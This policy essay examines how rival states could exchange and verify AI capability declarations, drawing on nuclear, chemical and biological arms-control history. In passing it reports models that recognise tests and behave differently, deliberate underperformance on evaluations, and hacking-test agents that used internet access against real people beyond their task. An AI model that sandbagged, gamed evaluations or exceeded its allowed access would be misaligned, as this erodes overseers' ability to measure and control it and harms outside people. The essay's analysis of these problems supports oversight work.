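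AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows how the score changes with the amount of computing used. If the curve is still rising at the end, the rival knows that the model can do more. If it levels off, that would be the closest thing to an upper limit, although McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can also level off because the test had a time limit or handled long runs badly. States that exchanged curves would have to run much longer tests, and AISI is still working on ways to predict results at high levels of computing from runs that use less.

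### Why scores don't add up

Even with identical settings, one model's lead over another depends on the tasks. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on work its staff do, such as designing charts and planning research. Employees graded the results by hand against a checklist of what they would expect from a colleague. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met that standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, but on these tasks Fable averaged 82 percent and Astra 65 percent.

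Other tests favour Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and cybersecurity, but called it bad at software engineering. The companies' previous models show a similar split. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software alone. A planner who feared automated hacking would probably care more about the software score and so rank Claude Fable 5.1 first.

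A higher score on a single test with fixed settings generally means a better model, but scores can't be added or divided the way tank counts can. Two brigades with 100 tanks each have 200 between them, and an army with 2,000 tanks has twice as many as one with 1,000. Two models that each solve half of a test may not solve all of it between them, since they may fail on the same half. Nor does a score of 60 percent mean twice the ability of a score of 30 percent, because the remaining tasks may be far harder. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) make this point in *We tried to automate Epoch* about their 65 percent score, which might mostly reflect the easier items on the checklist. They would have rejected or revised every piece of work that earned it.

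Combining many tests into one statistical scale doesn't solve the problem. CAISI puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure). The 460-point gap therefore multiplies the odds by about 13. The table shows the effect on tasks of different difficulty.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance divided by DeepSeek's |
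|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 12 |
| 10% | 59% | 6 |
| 50% | 93% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.1 |

The same gap makes GPT-5.5 twelve times as likely to succeed at a very hard task but hardly more likely to succeed at an easy one. A rival couldn't use a single multiplier to express how much more dangerous GPT-5.5 is, so a score can't replace N or v in the worst-case formula. Scores on such scales can also change after a state has declared them. Lee reported a score of 164 for Fable 5.1, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) later reported 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, presumably because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in.

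Because scores mostly rank models, a state might do better to name a public model of about equal ability. CAISI does this when it reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro performs similarly to GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. A rival could then run GPT-5 with its own tools and as much computing as it liked to estimate what the declared model can do. The comparison would have to be field by field, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, even while they improve on average.

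### Looking strong and looking weak

States have reasons both to overstate and to understate their results. A state may want a high score to deter attack or impress investors, or a low one to avoid provoking a rival or to hide preparations for a surprise. CSIS expects some states to hide systems that perform badly, to protect their reputation, and others to stay out of an exchange to avoid revealing what they have.

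DeepSeek's own reporting shows how easily a developer can look strong without giving a false number. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro seemed level with American models about two months old. It scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and CAISI reproduced that result. CAISI also used PortBench, a private set of tasks that involve rewriting programs in another language, on which V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. On the hacking challenges, the scores were 32 and 46. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which the Chinese model did badly. Two states could also agree on a list in advance, and keep the questions secret so that neither could train a model on them.

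Keeping the test questions secret wouldn't stop a state from deliberately understating what its AI can do. It could submit last year's model, use poor tools, set a low token limit or train the model to fail on certain subjects. Faking a high score is harder, because the model still has to solve questions it hasn't seen. A rival should therefore believe a high score once it has ruled out cheating, but be much more cautious about a low one.

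A model may also distort its test results without its developer intending it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes models that recognise a test and then underperform or behave better than they otherwise would. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but in Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 the awareness seemed to influence a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Both figures come from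 tests of conduct, so they don't show that ability scores are too low, but they give a suspicious rival another reason to doubt a low score.

### Testing a rival's public models

When a state's companies publish their models' weights, a rival doesn't need a declaration. It can download a model, choose the tests and use as much computing power as it likes, and the state can't arrange a weak result. The American government's CAISI already does this regularly with Chinese models. It began with DeepSeek's in 2025 and has since tested others, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found to be only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

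Other testers get fairly similar results. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American leaders across five fields. On hacking alone, AISI found that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart report a gap of 6 to 7 months for the best open-weight model in October 2026. The three used different tests, so their agreement is decent evidence that the gap is real.

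Beijing may still doubt CAISI's motives. CAISI's stated duties include representing American interests abroad and guarding American technology against foreign regulation, and the announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation emphasised shortcomings and security risks. But Chinese researchers don't have to trust CAISI's results on public tests, because they can repeat those tests on the same weights. They can't repeat PortBench, where V4 Pro did notably worse, because CAISI keeps its tasks private, which protects the test from cheating.

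Testing a country's public models leaves out the models its companies keep closed and any that its armed forces have trained or modified for themselves. The best public model is a useful minimum for what those forces could be running, but a rival would still have to guess how much better the military models are.

### Joint tests and their limits

The UK and US institutes have also tested a foreign model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model and a few days before its weights were due to be released. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, in which models attack 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average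 of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, testers who made only three attempts would have had a 73 percent chance of seeing it fail every time, and an attacker who made twenty would have had an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the rate well, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so success there is weaker evidence of what the model could do against well-protected systems.

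The institutes turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. A joint test between rivals would require the same, and a developer might hesitate to give a foreign government an unprotected model. Britain and the United States are also close allies, and they were examining a third country's model, so their agreement on a method does not show that Washington and Beijing could agree on one.

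About a dozen governments already have staff who could take part in an exchange. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count institutes similar to Britain's AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan. They add that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on goodwill. A joint exchange that included closed models would need the companies' consent or new laws, and a defence ministry would have to agree separately.

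Running the tests can also be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that let it resume most testing about two months later. If something similar happened during a test between rival countries, the one whose systems were hit might mistake it for an attack.

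### Testing a model without seeing it

Rivals may be able to test each other's closed models without handing them over. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a pilot by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study private data. The pilot ran code on private data from more than one organisation. All the participants could inspect the code before it ran, and none had to reveal its data to the others. In a test between states, one state would supply the model's weights and the other would supply the questions, and both would stay private. The tester would get the score but not the model, and the tested state would learn nothing it could use to train for the next round.

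The method depends on hardware that keeps a computation secret while it runs. Recent Nvidia chips offer one version, called confidential computing. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't trust it with state secrets, because its designers didn't build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, so both the British and American institutes now have some connection to this work.

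For more sensitive models, Harack would again use recording hardware and a separate data center that both sides guard. The hardware would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short code that depends on the exact weights but doesn't reveal them. If the weights submitted for testing didn't match the code, the state had brought a different file. On computers fitted with the hardware, this would stop a state from running one model and submitting a weaker one, but it wouldn't rule out a stronger model on other computers.

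A sealed test would also make it harder to find out what a model can do. Testers normally read a failed attempt, fix the instructions or tools, and try again. If they received only a score, they couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or had misread the question. The code could report a few agreed reasons for failure, such as running out of tokens, but every extra detail would reveal more about the model.

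### What detailed results give away

Some details would be dangerous to share with anyone. The transcript of a successful break-in contains a working attack, which a score such as 20 of 41 targets doesn't reveal. For ExploitBench the risk is modest, because the flaws are already known and careful users will have updated their browsers. If nobody had reported the flaw, the rival could use the attack until someone repaired the software. The risk is probably greater in biology, because a method for making a pathogen more dangerous can't be blocked by a software update. Even the test questions can be hazardous. Harack notes that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may have to contain such knowledge.

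The test settings needed to interpret a score can also help an attacker. If a public model completes an attack with certain tools and 100 million tokens, describing the setup partly explains how to repeat the attack. The two institutes still published the token limit for The Last Ones, and reported that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. Publishing this seems reasonable for a model that anyone would soon be able to download and test, but it would be harder to justify for a closed military model, whose abilities outsiders couldn't discover for themselves.

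Governments could exchange scores by field, along with the main test settings, and let a few cleared specialists read the transcripts in a secure room. Reporting only a pass or a fail would reveal even less. New START's inspectors worked under a similar restriction when they counted covered warheads. They could still count the warheads under the covers, but without the transcripts a rival can't tell whether a model cheated to get its score or failed on purpose.

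## Is it enough to declare that a capability threshold has been crossed?

Governments that exchanged test scores would soon be arguing about token limits and transcripts. They could instead ask each other only whether any model in the country has passed an agreed level of ability. The number of copies would then not matter, because a model that can design a new pathogen, for example, gives a rival reason to worry even if the state holds only one copy. AI companies already make such declarations about their own models, and Anthropic made one to American securities regulators in November 2026.

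### Yes-or-no declarations in arms control

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, regardless of the size of their arsenals. China, which had first tested a bomb in 1964 and held very few, got the same status as the United States, which had about 30,000.

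A test explosion makes a good dividing line because other countries can detect it and nobody has to interpret it. But it misses states that build nuclear weapons without testing them. Israel neither confirms nor denies having any. South Africa secretly built six, apparently without a test, and disclosed them only in 1993, after dismantling them. The cut-off date prevents a state that explodes its first device later, as India did in 1974, from gaining nuclear-weapon-state status, so testing earns no legal reward. An AI agreement couldn't use such a date, because rivals would want to hear about future crossings.

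The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) requires every member, including the many that have no chemical weapons, to declare whether it has any, so a missing answer doesn't count as a "no". A member can still give a false answer. Syria's 2013 declaration had gaps that inspectors were still trying to close a decade later.

People decide that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold after reading test results, staff surveys and forecasts. Outsiders cannot observe the crossing as they could an explosion.

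### Do AI developers draw the same lines?

Most capability thresholds come from companies' own safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four, of which two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns AI systems with enough access to commit serious sabotage. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also cover hacking, for which Anthropic has no threshold. The table simplifies the thresholds' wording.

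| | Biology | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: helps people with basic technical training make a known weapon. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed for a new one | None | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | Lower: helps a novice make a known weapon. Higher: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one | Lower: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Higher: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems | Lower: equals a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Higher: makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 |
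| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with modest resources cause severe harm | Helps attackers cause severe harm | Lower: substantially speeds up AI progress. Higher: automates a research team |

In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. For fields including biology, hacking and AI research, it sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to have published nothing comparable by the end of that year.

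The lower biology thresholds would be the easiest to merge, since Anthropic and OpenAI already describe nearly the same person doing nearly the same thing. The AI research thresholds would be harder. Suppose AI progresses three times as fast as it did in 2024, and both companies measure from that year. Anthropic's threshold would have been crossed, but OpenAI's, which is higher, would not. Two governments using those definitions could therefore make opposite declarations about equally advanced laboratories.

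Even if states defined a threshold in identical words, they would need to agree on how much evidence is required to declare that a model has crossed it. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as past the lower biology threshold as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. The Shanghai researchers tested a range of models that same month and reported only that they couldn't rule out that most had crossed their yellow line for biology. Anthropic asks countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, but concedes that it can't yet specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

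The companies also set these thresholds mostly out of fear that a customer or a thief would misuse a model. A government that already employs expert biologists gains little from a model that helps novices, so a rival would learn almost nothing about that government's weapons from a "yes" on the lower biology threshold. Hacking and AI research are closer to what rival states fear from each other. Anthropic's definition of the research threshold refers to fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power.

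### What Anthropic declared in November 2026

Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if it can "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. This second condition also requires that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and that the trend looks likely to speed up further.

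The table shows what the company and METR said publicly about that threshold over four months. It draws mostly on *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it declared | What a foreign government could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration of less than a factor of 2 | Faster research, by an unknown amount |
| 2 November | Share-sale filing | "May imminently meet" the threshold; no current model designated | A crossing is close |
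| 5 November | METR's review | Models of 15 July had plausibly crossed | The earlier "no" was doubtful |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, though "uncertain" | The newest released model is not the reason for any crossing |
| 10 November | Amended filing | Met, judging by expected future models | Anthropic expects a large speed-up |

The last two statements are compatible, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers where Anthropic expects its research to go. But an analyst abroad would report a "no" after reading only the card and a "yes" after reading only the filing. Neither document gives the size of the expected speed-up. Zinner points out that the filing also doesn't identify the future models or give a date.

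Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as it and existing holders prepared to sell 825 million shares to the public. A foreign reader has some reason to believe the filing, since American law penalises companies that mislead investors, but also some reason to doubt it, because a company selling shares may benefit from appearing far ahead. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report on the filing of 2 November, observed that the disclosures help Anthropic stress its technical advantage but also warn investors that faster research could bring new safety constraints and slow the company's business.

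Because the definition is public, a rival can also work out what a "yes" would imply. Anthropic gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means making two years of progress, an 81-fold gain, in one year. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which would have taken three years at the old rate.

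In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extends the calculation, using a slightly lower range of two to three times. If labour and experimental computing contribute equally to finding better methods, speeding up the methods by a factor of x with no extra computing takes x² times as much labour, or four to nine times. Later discoveries are also harder to make, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve. Cotra calls the estimate of ten very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption of equal contributions. A rival that accepted it would conclude that Anthropic's researchers do, or soon will do, ten days' work each day.

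### How METR's findings fit the threshold

METR's assessment gave outsiders more information than a yes or no. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

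The threshold of 2 falls inside that interval, so the measurement doesn't settle whether it has been crossed. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for that guess.

METR had the right to say when a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The list is useful to a foreign government even without the evidence. According to Zinner, it shows that Anthropic withheld forecasts for future models, which the determination of 10 November depended on. So outsiders can check some of the case that progress has already accelerated, but very little of the case Anthropic relied on.

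A foreign government would also ask how independent METR is. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though the companies it evaluates give it access to their models. METR criticised Anthropic's public wording, which suggests that it is independent. China would still be relying on an American organisation that Anthropic had invited.

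The dispute over that wording shows how much a yes-or-no declaration can leave out. The public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the same report. In the ninefold example, 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year and 2 means an 81-fold gain. A rival would prepare for both in the same way, although only the second crosses the threshold.

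### Who decides, and who checks a "no"?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on the company's risk assessments. The board and an independent trust hear about the decision afterwards, and the trust can ask for an outside review. Otherwise, Anthropic has to commission one only if it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and then redacts important parts of its report. A rival would most want an outside check on a conclusion that the threshold had not been crossed, but Anthropic has to commission one in that case only if the trust asks.

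METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models had not crossed the threshold. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. An earlier METR review (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk from automated research but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A hostile government that read only the report would have had good grounds to reject a conclusion that was probably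 right.

Before a state can declare that a capability threshold has been crossed, its government has to find out whether it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urges the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. A government that needed a subpoena to get this information could hardly certify the status of its companies' models to China. With military models, the government knows whether the threshold has been crossed but has the most reason to hide it.

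If a state declares that it has not crossed a capability threshold, one hidden model above the threshold makes the declaration completely false, whereas a tank count that omits a few tanks is still nearly right. Testing the state's public models won't necessarily expose the error. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had continued at its old pace, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when the internal models were included.

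A state that honestly declares it has not crossed a threshold can also be wrong, partly because tests understate what models can do. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing of 2 November that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

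### Moving the line, or leaving the answer out

If crossing a threshold brings burdensome duties, whoever defines it has a reason to set it just above what their AI can do. Anthropic's record is ambiguous on this. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, with a caveat about how confidently it could rule that out. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the main risks from models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. *Section 2*, a summary of a later system card, describes the new version as putting less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk.

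Anthropic's stated reason for the change was that one company can't make AI safe by holding back while others continue. It declared the new threshold met less than nine months later, which counts against the suspicion that it changed the threshold to avoid meeting it. But it issued five versions of the policy between February and July. A rival would need to know which version a declaration referred to. A treaty would have to fix the definition so that no party could revise it alone, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with its definition of a nuclear-weapon state, which hasn't changed since 1968.

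The absence of an announcement is also difficult to interpret. Zinner found no separate announcement of Anthropic's determination in its newsroom or on its policy page. The amended filing included the new statement and omitted the earlier sentence that no current model had been designated. An analyst who checked only the announcements would have assumed that nothing had changed.

States could avoid this by answering for every threshold each time, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do, and by allowing more than two answers. "Cannot rule out" would describe the Shanghai biology results better than yes or no. "Expected" would distinguish a forecast about future models from a finding about an existing one. But a cautious or secretive government could choose "cannot rule out" every time. A rival could ask for the reasons, but that would mean asking for the evidence the simple declaration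 was meant to keep private.

### Does a "yes" reassure anyone?

The effect of a declaration probably depends on the threshold. When Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, it was describing a danger to every country, since terrorists who used the model could harm the United States and China alike. Declaring that such a threshold has been crossed, and describing the safeguards in place, could help another government prepare without suggesting that the model's owner planned to attack it.

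Crossing a threshold in AI research is more alarming because it implies a growing lead. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings points to superintelligence within a year. A government that believed this might negotiate at once, but it might also buy more chips, drop its own safety checks or try to steal the weights. A "yes" based on forecasts would alarm that government without giving it the evidence to judge whether the alarm was justified.

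Companies already treat a rival's progress as a reason to hurry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as arguing that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it automates AI research. But Anthropic's policy also promises to delay development as needed if the company has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. A competitor's credible declaration that it is not close to the threshold could therefore slow Anthropic down, while a declaration that it has crossed the threshold would release Anthropic from that promise. If two states had similar policies, each would want to be able to verify the other's claim not to be close before relying on it.

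Once both sides have declared that they crossed the threshold, neither can tell from the declarations who is ahead or by how much. States could add higher thresholds, as OpenAI has done, but each would need its own definition and evidence. Nuclear status had the same limitation. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons when the SALT talks began, and they still had to count launchers.

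## What does the Biological Weapons Convention show about declaring facilities?

Negotiators on biological weapons had no launchers to count and no test explosions to detect. They also faced the same problem that makes a count of AI models nearly useless, since a state can grow a large stock of a pathogen from a tiny sample. Given enough nutrients and tank space, a gram of bacteria that doubled every hour would become about a tonne in 20 hours. A rival who knows how much a state has in its freezers today can therefore infer almost nothing about next month's stock.

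Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged information about laboratories, research programmes and vaccine plants rather than amounts of material. The exchange has mostly failed to reassure rivals, for reasons that only partly apply to AI.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The convention took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapon. It had 189 members in September 2025, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), the UN office that serves the convention.

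Article I prohibits biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It sets no numerical limits and doesn't list banned agents. A vial of anthrax is legal in a laboratory developing a vaccine but illegal in one developing a bomb. *Advancing transparency and building trust in biodefense* (2022), an account of research at King's College London, explains that the ban depends on an intent to cause harm. This approach has remained useful because it covers pathogens that nobody could make in 1972, but inspectors can't observe or measure intent.

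Britain wrote the early drafts of the Convention and never expected inspectors to check compliance as they would for a nuclear treaty. Filippa Lentzos's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (UNIDIR, 2019) quotes a British minister as saying in 1968 that "no verification is possible" in the usual sense. Britain proposed partial substitutes, which the United States and the Soviet Union weakened. Members must pass national laws against biological weapons, consult one another about problems and help the victims of an attack. They can also complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

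These procedures have settled very little. In 1980 Sweden proposed a committee that, according to Jeremy Littlewood, whom Lentzos cites, would in effect have separated fact-finding from Security Council politics. Sweden won only a right for any member to call a meeting of experts. Cuba used this right in 1997 to accuse the United States of spreading a crop pest over Cuban territory. The meeting reached no verdict, though both governments accepted how it handled the complaint. In 2022 Russia complained to the Security Council about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with Russia.

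### What states report each year

Members agreed on annual returns in 1986, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) describes how the returns changed. At first they covered high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications and contacts between scientists. In 1991 members added defence programmes, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. In 2011 they dropped the form on scientific contacts, which is why the table has no Form D, and they have not changed the forms since.

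| Form | What a state reports | What a rival can infer | What a rival can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | High-security laboratories, with location and type of work | Where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens | Weapons work in ordinary laboratories |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes | Who does defensive research, and roughly how much | Whether the research would also help an attacker |
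| B | Outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern | A possible accident or weapons test | An outbreak with a false explanation |
| C | Publication of research | Whether scientists work openly | Secret work by the same scientists |
| E | Laws and regulations | Whether the state could prosecute offenders | Whether it does |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | What expertise the state may still have | Programmes it denies |
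| G | Vaccine plants | Equipment that could grow pathogens in bulk | Similar equipment in other industries |

An analyst learns most by comparing the forms with each other and with outside evidence. For example, if satellite images show a guarded laboratory that is missing from Form A, a rival can ask the state about it. But the forms would not let the rival calculate the largest attack the state could mount.

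Some entries are also much less informative than they used to be. Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *BWC confidence-building measures*, interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations. Interviewees pointed out that laboratory space and staff numbers now reveal less, because researchers can do on a small scale what once required growing dangerous pathogens in bulk. A lot of high-risk work also takes place in laboratories below the highest safety level, which the returns may not cover. A declaration of training compute similarly becomes less informative as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

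### Who files, and who reads the returns?

The number of returns has grown slowly, from 30 in 1987 to 71 in 2010, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2011). Governments disagree about whether filing is obligatory, and no more than half of the members filed in any year before 2021. A record 113 members, about 60 percent, filed in 2024, and 108 had filed in 2025 by 12 September.

Most of these returns are closed to the public. In August 2025 Daniel Feakes, who heads the small UN office that collects them, told delegates that states had made 65 percent of that year's returns available only to other governments (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). Outsiders could therefore read only about 36 returns. Thirty-five members had never filed one, down from 62 in 2020.

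Governments can read every return, but few seem to. Feakes's office polled about 60 officials at a 2024 workshop for people who prepare returns. Only 7 percent, about four people, regularly read other countries' returns, and 59 percent did so rarely or never. The sample is small, and intelligence analysts may read more than these officials do. But Shearer and colleagues also found little sign that governments use the data much. The returns arrive in six languages, and by one estimate, translating them by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the convention's budget. Feakes's office has four staff and no mandate to analyse what states report.

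No one checks the returns either. The experts interviewed by Shearer and colleagues worried about deliberate and unintentional omissions and errors, since states differ even on what counts as biological defence. They thought a government was unlikely to report anything incriminating. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention confidence-building measures* (2011) argued for regular collective reviews, and 77 percent of the officials polled in 2024 saw value in discussing the returns together.

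Regular filing hasn't removed suspicion either. Russia's delegate told the same 2025 meeting that the country had taken part every year since 1987, but the United States still concludes in its recent compliance reports that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention but expanded its own biological weapons programme after signing it. From the mid-1970s, much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, some of which also made civilian products. The programme depended on production capacity as well as stocks. Ken Alibek, who ran a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and later defected, said it could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax within months of an order. Even a truthful peacetime declaration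 of the plant's stocks would have left out most of the threat.

Moscow filed the annual returns while the programme was near its peak, but they didn't expose it. Form B would probably not have revealed the cause of the worst known accident. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade, so they would presumably have done the same on the form.

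Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four sites and left convinced that the work was offensive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it was in 1992.

### Iraq's changing declarations

UN inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its biological weapons and give them up. Iraq first denied having any, then admitted only to a small military research programme. It presented its main production plant, al-Hakam, as an animal-feed factory. Inspectors visited the plant in 1991 but couldn't prove it was anything else.

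The best evidence came from suppliers' records, which showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply. Its hospitals could have used only a tiny part of that, and Iraq couldn't account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. After Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan that August, Iraq admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Inspectors had al-Hakam destroyed in 1996.

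Iraq claimed that it had secretly destroyed the weapons themselves in 1991, but it had kept too few records to prove this. The American government cited the missing anthrax in its case for war, and after the 2003 invasion American investigators largely supported Iraq's account. Iraq had made false declarations for four years, and afterwards it couldn't reassure its enemies even when its main claim was true.

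### The protocol of 2001

In 1994 members of the convention set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their main defence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants to a new organisation. Its staff would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and could have investigated suspected violations elsewhere.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. American officials argued that visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and that visits would put defence research and drug companies' trade secrets at risk. They also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, which Iran and some other countries wanted to loosen.

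Supporters, including the European Union, replied that nobody expected certainty. A state with a secret programme would have to give each declared site a cover story and keep the stories consistent through years of visits, which would make cheating harder and riskier. Without the protocol, states would have only the voluntary returns.

Iraq's case supports both sides. Consistent with the American argument, inspectors with much stronger powers than the protocol offered had access to al-Hakam for years but could not prove what it was for. But their questions about the growth medium helped force Iraq to abandon a series of false declarations. The American objection therefore seems stronger for a small programme, which needs few unusual purchases, than for one that aims to fill missile warheads.

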